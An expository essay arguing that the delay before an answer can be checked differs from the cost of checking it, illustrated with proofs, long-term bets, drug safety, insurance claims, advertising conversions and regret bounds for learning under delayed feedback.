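# Feedback delay as a measure of verifiability, separate from the cost of checking

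## Feedback delay and checking cost as two separate measures

Feedback delay is the calendar time between giving an answer and being able to learn whether it was right. Checking cost is the money, labour or computation needed to judge one answer once the necessary evidence exists. Both make answers hard to verify, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often treat them as a single quality, "verifiability", but one can be high when the other is low. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for checking mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A typical check finishes in well under a second. A forecast that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, will be higher in ten years than it is today is also easy to check, since anyone with an internet connection can look up the result for free,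 but they have to wait ten years to do so.

A real bet of this kind ran from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017. Warren Buffett predicted that the S&P 500 would outperform a portfolio of funds of hedge funds after fees, and the firm Protégé Partners bet against him. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet*, the index fund returned 7.1% a year and the hedge funds 2.2%. Anyone with the figures can compare the two returns in a minute. (The hedge funds' names never became public, so outsiders had to rely on the foundation, which hosted and judged the bet.) But comparing them early would not have settled the bet. Protégé's side led at first, and Buffett's went ahead only in the fifth year, so a judge who called the result at the end of 2011 would have picked the loser.

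### Verification, resolution and scoring

Verifying an answer means establishing whether it meets an agreed standard of correctness. A proof contains everything the checker needs, but a forecast cannot be verified until resolution, when someone settles and records the outcome so that a scorer can compare the forecast with it. Computer scientists who study data streams call this wait "verification latency". *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as T(y) − T(x), where T(x) is the time a case arrives and T(y) is the time its true label arrives.

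Feedback delay depends more on the question and the standard of correctness than on the subject area. Software is usually the example of a domain with quick feedback, because a test suite can check a change in seconds or minutes. It can take much longer to learn whether the same change is free of defects. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites measurements in which defects came to light from one day to more than 11 years after the change that caused them, with medians mostly near or below 90 days.

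Forecasts are usually probabilities, and one outcome cannot show that a probability was simply right or wrong. The Brier score instead measures the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in January 2008 someone gave Buffett an 80% chance of winning his bet. He won, so the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If he had lost, it would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A person who believes 80% and reports it can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they claimed certainty instead, they could expect a worse score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The score is easy to calculate, but the outcome was not known until ten years after the forecast.

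AI developers have built a training method on automatic checks. In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that the rewarded outputs become more likely. For language models the reward commonly came from a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version in which a checking function takes the second model's place. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the loop:

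1. The training program draws a question and gives it to the model.
2. The model writes several candidate solutions.
3. A verifier returns 1 for each solution it judges correct and 0 for each of the others.
4. An update to the model's parameters raises the probability of the solutions that scored 1, and the program draws the next question.

In training on formal proofs, as Xin and colleagues note, a single step typically involves thousands of candidates.

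This definition sets no time limit on the check. A Brier score is also an automatic check, and a program could compute one for every ten-year forecast a model makes, once the outcomes are known. Yet the domains that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists for the method are mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games. In all of them the check can run as soon as the answer or game is finished, so in practice "verifiable" here means that a result can be checked immediately.

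### Wei's five conditions for a trainable task

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei broke verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
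4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to a problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

The second and third bear on time, but they do not distinguish a slow computation from a wait on the world. A very large proof illustrates this. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) settled a century-old question by showing that 160 is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can each be given one of five colours so that no sum a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour. The computer-generated proof takes up more than two petabytes, and checking it took a little over 36 CPU-years (a CPU-year is one processor working for a year).

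This proof and the ten-year forecast score the same on Wei's conditions. Neither is fast to verify, but both are scalable, because many such proofs can be checked in parallel with enough machines, and a thousand ten-year forecasts can resolve on the same day. However, more machines can shorten the wait only for the proof. Heule ran 2,400 copies of the solving program at once and finished 14 CPU-years of solving in less than three days. At that rate, 36 CPU-years of checking would take between five and six days.

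Wei's examples also mix the two cases. The tasks Wei describes as taking longer to verify than to propose include both fact-checking an essay and testing whether a novel diet is good for the general population, which "would take years". Checking the essay takes labour, so ten fact-checkers would finish sooner than one, but testing the diet requires waiting years for its effects on people. Wei also observes that research done in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a set of test cases, can make checking easier. That helps when someone can work out the answers beforehand, which nobody can do for the diet.

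Merging the two measures does little harm for Wei's purpose of predicting what AI will learn quickly, because a slow check of either kind limits the feedback available for training. It does more harm to someone deciding what to do about a slow domain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and grades verifiability as one number between 0 and 1, the degree to which a machine can check the output. Standard reports and product strategy both score low because a human must review them. A reviewer can finish checking a report in an afternoon, but reading a strategy in the same time won't show whether it works.

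### The two measures side by side

An earlier essay, Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, separates speed from cost, charting domains by how fast and how cheaply each supplies a reward. In the essay's account, games supply it quickly and cheaply, while in much of the physical world data costs more and feedback takes longer. This correlation is probably why so many writers use one word for both measures, but they should be kept separate because feedback in some domains is fast but expensive, or slow but cheap.

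| | Early: the evidence exists at once | Late: the evidence arrives after months or decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to check** | A Lean proof, typically checked in under a second | A ten-year bet on a share index: look up two returns and compare them |
| **Costly to check** | The proof of Schur Number Five: 36 CPU-years of checking, which many machines can share | A claim that a school reform raised adult earnings: wait for the pupils to grow up, then trace them and estimate what they would have earned without it |

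The bottom right cell is the worst case, because checking is still difficult after the wait. When the pupils are forty, their earnings are on record, but analysts have to estimate what they would have earned under the old system, and they may argue over that estimate for years.

Gomes and colleagues offer a precedent for a grid like this one. They cross immediate and delayed labels with full and partial labelling, and note that labels are often missing because labelling is costly. They then define an unlabelled case as one with infinite delay. This is mathematically tidy, but it doesn't separate labels that nobody paid for from labels that can never be obtained. Practitioners would want to know the difference, because they could buy the first kind.

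### Producing an outcome and reading it

Most of the expense of a cancer drug trial comes from recruiting patients, treating them and following them for years. Recording whether a patient is alive at the end is simple, so the trial's total expense doesn't by itself place it in the bottom right cell, where feedback is slow and checking is expensive. The cost of producing an outcome is a third quantity, separate from the delay and from the cost of reading the result.

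The share index bet had almost no production cost, since the market would have moved anyway. Lending lies in between. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that in credit decisions the true label appears only for applicants whom the lender accepts. The lender can check for free in its own accounts whether an accepted borrower repaid, but it can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by making the loan and risking the money.

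Spending on producing the evidence can also make it cheaper to interpret. Researchers running a randomized trial pay for a comparison group at the outset, so the analysis is fairly routine once the deaths are recorded. The school reform had no such group, so its analysts have to spend more on the analysis at the end. Neither kind of spending shortens the feedback delay, which depends on how long the patients live and how long the pupils take to grow up.

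### Long tasks, sparse rewards and rare events

Feedback delay is different from the length of a task, though the two are easily confused. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* explains that the evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can do by how long a person with the right expertise would need. That time is spent working, before there is any answer to check. A proof that takes a mathematician a year to formalise can be run through a proof checker on the day it is finished. A forecaster can write down a ten-year prediction in a minute, but it takes ten years to find out whether it was right.

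Sparse rewards are a separate problem from both delay and checking cost. Educating Silicon describes this problem in mathematics and programming, where the feedback is only a yes or no, with no hint about how to fix a rejected attempt, and a model may use a lot of computation before it finds anything that passes. The rejection still arrives in a second, and the remedy of making more attempts has worked well. The essay first credited OpenAI's progress to rewarding the intermediate steps of an argument, then added a correction a few weeks later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that rewarding final results was enough. Feedback can also be plentiful but late. For example, a forecaster who predicts a thousand separate quantities for 2036 will get a thousand detailed results, but must wait until 2036 for all of them.

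Rare events are hard to monitor because there are few cases, even though each one may be visible the moment it occurs. Prati and de Faria show that a short window of data may contain no instance of a rare class, in which case the share of such instances that the model caught is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Watching more places at once relieves this shortage. If components fail independently at a constant rate, on average once in 1,000 years each, the expected wait for a failure is 1,000 years for someone watching one component and one year for someone watching 1,000. In contrast, enrolling 1,000 times as many patients in a study of survival ten years after treatment makes the answer more precise but does not make it available sooner.

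### Is delay only another cost?

An economist may reply that all this merely describes an expensive kind of checking. Waiting ties up capital and leaves somebody exposed to the result, and both have a price, so delay should go into the cost figure with everything else. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build the idea into a model of an economy full of AI agents. For each task they set

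cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

and count the task as verifiable if this cost falls below a verification budget. Their reasoning is that verification includes the period during which an error can stay hidden. A venture capitalist may need little time to assess an investment but is, in their phrase, "on the hook" for it over many years.

Delay costs money, and there is evidence that it changes what firms do. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams studied cancer research, where trials of treatments for late-stage disease are shorter than trials of early treatment or prevention. They found that private investment is skewed toward projects with shorter trials, and their model offers corporate short-termism and the fixed term of patents as possible reasons.

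The formula does not distinguish the cost of enduring a delay from the cost of removing it. With the same expert, a ten-year outcome costs about 31 million times as much to verify as a ten-second one, although reading the two results may take equal effort. At that range, the formula measures liability. Doubling the budget doubles the longest delay that still counts as verifiable, but the extra money only pays someone to carry the risk for longer and does not make the answer arrive sooner. Experience, the other factor in the formula, helps because a seasoned expert can "intuit or simulate" the outcome without waiting for it. This produces a forecast, which is often useful but will eventually have to be checked too. Catalini and colleagues partly concede the point. The caption to their map of tasks describes a region where the delay is so long that verification is infeasible at any budget,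 but the formula alone implies no such region for any finite delay.

Spending more money does sometimes bring an earlier answer, and the objection is strongest in those cases. Whether it does usually depends on whether the fact already exists. A fraudulent card payment is fraudulent from the first second, but confirmation takes weeks in Prati and de Faria's example; a bank that phones the cardholder the same evening may learn of the fraud weeks sooner. Similarly, a software defect is in the code from the day of the change, and more testers may find it before the users do. Catalini and colleagues recommend spending on monitoring and audit records to shorten the delay. Money also helps when the question concerns a rate, because observing more units yields more events per year, and when the obstacle is computation. However, adding computing capacity shortens the delay only up to a point. In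 tests reported in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), increasing the number of parallel Lean workers from 32 to 64 raised throughput by 15%, but increasing it to 96 added less than 1%, apparently because each batch had to wait for its slowest proof.

Engineers can speed up some physical processes by ageing a material under heat or load, and researchers can measure an early indicator instead of waiting for the final outcome. Both methods answer a question close to the original one, so the people using them have to show that the two answers agree. Of the three remedies that Budish and colleagues consider, only letting trials measure something other than death shortens the wait. Research subsidies and patent changes make a long trial more worthwhile for a firm, but the trial takes just as long.

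One can separate the two measures in a particular case by asking when the answer would arrive if the budget were unlimited. It would arrive this week for Heule's proof and perhaps next month for a hidden software defect. For the ten-year forecast, it would still arrive on the date written in the forecast.

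## How to measure the delay in a given domain

### Choosing the outcome

The delay depends on the standard of correctness, so the first step is to choose the outcome. Researchers can judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, or wait longer and judge it by how long patients live. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) compared trials behind American approvals of 107 cancer drugs for 188 uses, and found that trials measuring tumour response were on average 19 months shorter than trials measuring survival.

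Advertisers also have to choose which outcome to measure. A shopper may click on an advert, buy a coat a few days later and return it the week after. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) treats the time from click to purchase and the time from purchase to refund as two delays in sequence. An advertiser who wants to count only the coats that customers keep has to wait for both. It is safest to write down the chosen outcome before looking at any data, since it is tempting to pick whichever one arrives soonest.

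### The four parts of the delay

After someone gives an answer, the consequence has to occur, someone has to observe it and report it, and people have to settle any dispute about it. An insurer that sells disability cover goes through all four steps before it learns whether it priced a policy correctly. *Estimation for multistate models subject to reporting delays and incomplete event adjudication* (Buchardt, Furrer and Sandqvist, 2023) uses the example of a construction worker who falls and can no longer work full time. It models the reporting delay and the adjudication (the decision on whether a claim meets the policy's criteria) separately from the injury. The table also includes observation, which matters more for illnesses than for falls.

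| Part | In disability insurance | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The worker falls, perhaps years after buying the policy | Usually nothing |
| Observation | A doctor establishes that the worker cannot return to full-time work | More frequent examinations |
| Reporting | The worker files a claim | Better records, or a duty to report |
| Settlement | The insurer obtains clinical assessments and accepts or rejects the claim | More assessors, and criteria that leave less to argue about |

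Examining patients more often shortens the delay by an amount that is easy to estimate. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 94 glaucoma patients whom doctors saw every six months. If the disease is equally likely to worsen at any time between visits, doctors learn of it three months late on average. Monthly visits would cut this delay to about two weeks, but wouldn't change how long the disease takes to worsen.

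Settlement can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the case. Buchardt and colleagues mention a committee that meets infrequently and reviews all open cases at once, so the delay is the time until the next meeting and could be shortened by meeting more often. Quick settlements can also be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events, has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways.

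Few studies measure the parts of the delay separately, but *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) comes close to doing so. Among the medicines studied, the median time from launch to the first published report of the harm was 8 years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was 6 years. (The median for the whole period was 18 years; the medians of two parts need not add up to the median of the total.) The first interval combines occurrence, observation and reporting. A patient may have suffered the reaction within weeks of the launch without anyone connecting it to the drug, and doctors often fail to report the reactions they do see. Better records could help with both problems. The second interval consists of gathering further evidence and deciding what to do. Drugs whose harms were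 reported sooner were not withdrawn any faster after the first report, so shortening one part of the delay may not shorten the next.

### The share of cases resolved by a given time

An average describes a delay poorly when a few cases take far longer than the rest. The share of cases resolved by each time t describes it better. Statisticians usually plot the share still unresolved, which they call a survival curve.

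The difficulty is that some cases have not resolved when the analyst looks at them. These are censored cases: an answer that is seven months old and still open has a delay of more than seven months, but nobody knows how much more. Leaving such cases out would discard mainly the slow ones. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses each case for as long as someone has observed it. At each time when a case resolves, the analyst counts the cases still under observation just before it (n) and the cases that resolve (d). The share outstanding at time t is then the product of all the factors up to that time:

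S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Suppose an adviser made ten recommendations over the past two years. Four have resolved, after 2, 5, 9 and 14 months. The other six, made 4, 7, 12, 16, 20 and 24 months ago, are still open.

| Months after the advice | Cases under observation | Cases resolving | Share outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 79% × 5/6 = 66% |
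| 14 | 4 | 1 | 66% × 3/4 = 49% |

The count falls from ten to eight between the first two rows because one case has resolved and another is only four months old, so it provides no data on month five. The estimated median delay is 14 months, the point where the curve first drops below one half. The median of the four resolved cases alone is 7 months. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, and the standard error on the final 49% is about 19 percentage points.

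D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method. Censored cases must have the same prospects as those still under observation, early entrants must have the same prospects as late ones, and the dates must be accurate. The first assumption is reasonable when a case is open only because the data end today. It fails if the adviser's staff stop following up the recommendations that seem to be going badly.

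Sometimes the curve never falls to one half, so there is no median to report. Fricker, writing for ecancer, described a study of 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. The median time to the first safety event was 4.2 years, but only 31% of the drugs had such an event within ten years. The median can therefore describe only the drugs that had one. A reader who took it as the time needed to find out whether a new drug is safe would greatly underestimate the delay.

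Delay is harder to measure when a case enters the records only once its outcome appears, because the pending cases can't be counted. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. For example, a health agency may not know about an infected person until symptoms develop. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the mean time from infection with COVID-19 to symptoms in early 2020, which was 3.49 days before correction for the missing slow cases and 4.69 days after. The uncorrected figure would have supported a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14.

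The delays given earlier for software defects have the same weakness, because they leave out defects that nobody has found yet. The data on withdrawn medicines have it too. Onakpoya and colleagues found that harms came to light sooner for recently launched drugs, and they attribute this to better monitoring. They may be partly right, but their search ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could enter the sample only if it was withdrawn within about nine years.

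### Why the first cases to resolve mislead

Early results can also misrepresent the outcomes themselves. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether various events will happen within a year, and 20 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. After three months, five questions have resolved, all of them "yes". The 80 questions whose answer will be "no" can't resolve until the year is over. The resolved questions therefore show a rate of 100%, when the true rate is 20%. The rate is still 100% after nine months, when fifteen questions have resolved.

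Scoring only the resolved questions can reverse a ranking of forecasters. A forecaster who gives every event a 20% chance has a Brier score of 0.64 on the five resolved questions, while one who gives every event a 90% chance scores 0.01, which looks almost perfect. Over all 100 questions, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.65.

The bias runs the other way when a question asks whether something will last. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so before then the question could resolve only as "no". They found that at least 3.8% of one set of past questions used to test AI forecasters, and 10% of another, had resolved early in this way. A forecaster that knew the date of the test could work out those answers without skill at prediction.

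Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test. Selection must depend on a question's deadline, regardless of whether it has already resolved. A question about whether a civil war will begin before 2036 does not belong in a test held in 2026, even if the war has already begun. The test must also come long enough after the deadline to allow for late reports and disputes. Buchardt and colleagues describe the equivalent practice in insurance, where analysts use only events older than some cutoff. This introduces no systematic bias if the cutoff exceeds the longest combined delay for reporting and settlement, but it discards the newest data, which are the most useful for spotting a trend. The loss is very large for ten-year questions, since the rule excludes everything written in the past decade.

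Disputes can also bias the results. If insurers settle the obvious claims first, the acceptance rate among claims settled so far may differ from the final rate for all claims.

### Modelling the delay

Instead of waiting, an analyst can estimate how many outcomes are still to come. In the example of the 100 questions, an analyst who knows that the events fall evenly over the year would expect a quarter of them in the first three months. Five events so far then imply a total of 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20, which is correct. If the analyst wrongly assumed that half the events come in the first three months, the estimate would be ten.

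Online advertisers have used this approach for over a decade. They want to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, but they never observe a definite "no", only a customer who has not bought anything yet. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with purchases that came up to a month after the advert by training two models together. One predicts the probability p that a customer will ever buy, and the other predicts the delay if they do. The delay follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of waiting longer than e days is exp(−e/m), where m is the mean delay. The probability of seeing no purchase by day e is then

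(1 − p) + p × exp(−e/m)

The first term covers customers who will never buy and the second covers those who will buy later. Training adjusts the purchase model and the delay model to make the observed purchases and non-purchases as probable as possible. Suppose a customer has a 20% chance of buying and a mean delay of five days. If they have bought nothing after one day, the chance that they still will is 17%, so the lack of a purchase is only weak evidence that they never will. After 15 days the chance is about 1%, and the model can treat the click almost as a "no". After training, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains, the advertiser keeps the purchase model and discards the delay model.

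The exponential curve was convenient but probably too simple. Héliou, Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2020), in *Gradient-Free Online Learning in Games with Delayed Rewards*, report that more than 10% of purchases in Chapelle's data, from the advertising company Criteo, took over two weeks. A single exponential curve with 10% of purchases after two weeks would put only about 15% of all purchases in the first day. Yet in the Criteo data that *MTL-MHOL* (2026) uses, the large majority come within a day, and a few are spread over the next eleven days. Chapelle's model can approximate such a pattern because the mean delay varies with the customer and the advert. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) assumes no particular shape for the curve, and its model predicted purchases better on a real dataset. *MTL-MHOL* instead sorts purchases into four ranges of delay.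 For two private advertising customers in the same paper, the longest delays were only 22 and 18 hours, so an estimate from one advertiser may be badly wrong for another.

Later work also had to deal with models that retrain continuously. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) explain that waiting makes the labels more accurate but leaves the model out of date. One group of methods immediately counts a click without a purchase as a "no", then corrects the weights if a purchase arrives.

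In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) measures how much a learner can infer from the fact that a case has not yet resolved. Among the 100 questions, 15 of the 95 still open after three months will end as "yes", or 16%. After nine months it is 5 of 85, or 6%, so a question still open then is more likely to end as "no" than one open at three months. Gaikwad's measure adds this information to the share of cases resolved. It can also subtract from that share when one outcome is much more common than the other and the early cases are unrepresentative. But the method Gaikwad analyses assumes that the learner already knows how likely each unresolved case is to turn out positive, which an analyst in a new domain does not know.

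Delays are harder to estimate from a short record. Five events in the first three months could mean that twenty will occur evenly over the year, or that only five will occur and all of them came early. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, suggest estimating part of the model from an older group with complete follow-up and applying it to the new group. This improved accuracy in their experiments, but it depends on the two groups having similar delays.

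### A short form for reporting a delay

Five entries describe a domain's delay well enough for someone who has to act on it. The table lists them for the withdrawn medicines and for 52 cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*.

| Entry | Withdrawn medicines | Cancer drugs with accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome chosen | First withdrawal in any country because of a harmful reaction | First FDA safety action, from a new warning to a withdrawal |
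| Median | 18 years from launch | 2.2 years from approval, among the 36 drugs with an action |
| Slow tail | A quarter took more than 34 years | A quarter of the 36 took more than 3.8 years |
| Share never resolved | Unknown, since the sample contains only withdrawn drugs | 16 of 52 (31%) had no action |
| Dominant part | The time until the first report, with a median of 8 years against 6 for the time from report to withdrawal | Not measured |

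The median delay should be reported with the share of cases that never resolved. The median was 2.2 years for the 36 cancer drugs that had an action, but for all 52 drugs it is closer to 3.8 years, because the 26th action came near the upper quartile of the 36. This assumes that every drug was followed for that long. The unresolved share should separate cases that are still open from those that closed without an answer, such as a question that its authors cancelled. Charniga and colleagues also recommend giving the number of cases and a margin of uncertainty for every estimate, and stating whether the figures are corrected for missing slow cases.

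The last entry is often blank because few records include separate dates for the event, its discovery, the report and the decision. Recording those four dates for each new case takes little work, and it lets a later reader see whether more inspectors or faster decisions would have brought the answer sooner.

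## How delay limits learning

A learner improves by acting, finding out what happened and changing what it does next. If outcomes take time d to arrive and each update takes time u, the learner can complete about T/(d + u) of these correction rounds in a period T. The table gives the number of rounds in five years (1,826 days), assuming that updates take almost no time.

| Feedback delay | Correction rounds in five years |
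|---|---|
| One day | 1,826 |
| 180 days | 10 |
| Ten years | 0 |

The update time matters mostly when the delay is short. Over five years, a team whose outcomes arrive after a day would get 1,826 rounds if it could retrain its model instantly, but only 228 if retraining took a week. If outcomes arrived after 180 days, a week of retraining would reduce the number of rounds only from 10 to 9. With a ten-year delay, the learner gets no correction within the five years unless it trains on past events or accepts an early indicator in place of the outcome.

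Working on many cases in parallel provides more data in each round of feedback without increasing the number of rounds. A forecaster who answers a thousand questions every 180 days can measure their errors far more precisely than one who answers a single question, but both get ten chances to act on what they find. If the forecaster instead answers a few questions every day, results arrive daily after the first 180 days, and the forecaster can update daily too. But each result concerns an answer given 180 days earlier, before any of the recent corrections. It takes another 180 days to find out whether today's correction worked, so the forecaster can still make only about ten successive corrections that each build on the result of the last.

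### When more cases can replace more rounds

Some problems need very few rounds. Suppose a hospital has three treatments with fixed success rates and wants to find the best one while giving as few patients as possible a worse one. This is a bandit problem, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a proof that about log log T rounds, or batches of patients, are enough to match the best performance possible with T patients. For a million patients, log log T is 2.6. The formula leaves out a constant, but a handful of rounds should be enough. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) considers a harder version, in which the learner does not know in advance how clearly the options differ, and finds that on the order of log log T rounds are both necessary and sufficient.

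Other problems need many rounds because each step depends on the one before. One example is a search for the lowest point of a valley in thousands of dimensions, where each dimension is an adjustable setting. The valley is convex, so it has no separate hollows to get stuck in. The searcher may test many points in each round, but *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) defines a round so that no test in it can depend on the answers to the others. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) proves that even a very large number of parallel tests cannot reduce the rounds to a polylogarithmic number. (If testing one point at a time takes a million steps, a polylogarithmic number might be a few hundred.) In most of the cases the paper studies, when the problem has enough dimensions, a parallel search needs nearly as many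 rounds as a one-point-at-a-time search needs steps.

*Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar result for valleys with some bumps. In high dimensions the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error the searcher will tolerate, and this holds for any fixed number of tests per round. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. These theorems describe the hardest functions in each class, so a real problem may be easier. Still, ten rounds in five years could be enough for the hospital but far too few for someone tuning thousands of settings that affect one another.

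### Regret with outstanding cases

Theorists use regret to measure how much a learner loses while it waits for feedback. Regret is how much worse the learner does in total than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose an investor chooses between two forecasting models every day for 10,000 days. If the better model is wrong on 3,000 days and the investor's choices are wrong on 3,100, the regret is 100, or 0.01 a day. Without delay, many good algorithms keep regret to about √n after n rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as n grows.

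Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what delay does to regret across a wide range of problems. In their model, each round goes as follows:

1. The environment chooses an outcome, and the learner makes a prediction without seeing it.
2. The prediction earns a reward, which the learner does not yet know.
3. The environment schedules the feedback on this prediction to arrive some number of rounds later.
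4. The learner receives any feedback due in this round, labelled with the predictions it belongs to.

The important quantity is the number of outstanding cases, meaning earlier predictions whose feedback has not arrived when the learner makes the next one. If every delay is 99 rounds, this number rises to 99 and stays there.

Their algorithm, BOLD (Black-box Online Learning under Delayed feedback), can adapt any method designed for immediate feedback. It runs several copies of the method:

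1. When a prediction is due, BOLD looks for a copy that is not waiting for feedback.
2. If every copy is waiting, it creates a new one.
3. It uses that copy's prediction and marks the copy as busy.
4. When the feedback arrives, it goes to the copy that made the prediction, which updates and becomes free again.

Each copy always has its feedback before it predicts again, so the guarantee for immediate feedback applies to every copy separately. BOLD needs one more copy than the largest number of outstanding cases, G. If the original method has regret of at most f(n) over n rounds, BOLD's regret is at most

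(G + 1) × f(n/(G + 1))

A method whose regret after n rounds is √n would have a regret of √10,000 = 100 after 10,000 rounds without delay. With a delay of 99, BOLD runs 100 copies of the method that take turns, so each copy makes 100 predictions and has a regret of √100 = 10. The total regret is 100 × 10 = 1,000. The average regret per round rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and lowering it to 0.01 would take a million rounds in total.

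If the delays vary at random with a mean of 99, Joulani and colleagues' formula puts the expected peak at no more than about 179 outstanding cases, even though a single delay may be much longer. The bound on regret then rises to about 1,340.

### Why delay costs more in a changing world

BOLD's guarantee holds even in the adversarial case, where outcomes can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. When outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner can do much better, because a result from 99 rounds ago is as informative as a new one.

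Joulani and colleagues use this fact in a second algorithm, which keeps a queue of results for each option. Whenever the underlying method wants to try an option, the algorithm gives it a stored result for that option. If the queue is empty, the algorithm keeps choosing the option in the real world until a result arrives. The regret is then at most the regret without delay plus, for each inferior option, its average shortfall multiplied by the largest number of its results outstanding. With the constant in this extra term set to 1, the regret in the example is about 100 + 99, or roughly 200. (The constant is 1 if there are two options and their average rewards differ by 1.)

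| Rounds | No delay | Delay of 99, fixed distribution | Delay of 99, arbitrary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | About 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 1,100 | 10,000 |

If outcomes come from a fixed distribution, the delay adds a one-time loss of about 100, which matters less as the rounds go on. If outcomes can change arbitrarily, the delay multiplies the regret by ten, no matter how long the learner continues.

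A construction in *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) gives the simplest reason for the difference. Suppose the right choice stays the same for 100 rounds and then changes unpredictably. With a delay of 99, the result of the first round in a block arrives just as the block ends, too late for the learner to use it. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner gets only 100 separate lessons, and each mistake counts 100 times. Its regret is therefore around √100 × 100 = 1,000, and no algorithm can avoid regret of this order.

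This argument is conclusive only when the learner eventually sees how every option would have turned out, as the investor does with two models that both publish forecasts. Joulani and colleagues acknowledged that they had no matching proof for learners who see only the result of their own choice. Such a learner could try different options within a block and learn more from it. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019) later showed that the cost of delay in this case need not multiply the cost of trying out the options. Its bound for k options is of the order

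√(kn) + √(D log k)

where D is the sum of all the delays. For 100 options and the same 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 3,100 if one ignores constants, compared with 10,000 for BOLD applied to a method with regret √(kn). So "multiplies" is too strong for some problems with arbitrary changes. But the second term still grows with the number of rounds, because every new round adds to D, whereas the extra loss under a fixed distribution stops growing.

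Most real domains lie between the two cases. A drug's effect on the body probably changes little while a trial runs, so old results remain useful. What persuades voters or moves a market may change before the feedback arrives.

### Uneven delays and moving targets

BOLD uses data wastefully. Each of its copies learns from only part of it, and the copies do not interact, as Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev point out in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019). With 100 copies, each learns from 1% of the outcomes. The paper's algorithm keeps a single set of weights on a pool of experts and updates it with every result that arrives.

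*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) also uses a single learner. It splits regret into the regret the learner would have with immediate feedback and a term that depends on how far the learner's predictions move while it waits for feedback. This gives a regret bound of order √T + √D over T rounds, where D is the total delay rather than the longest one.

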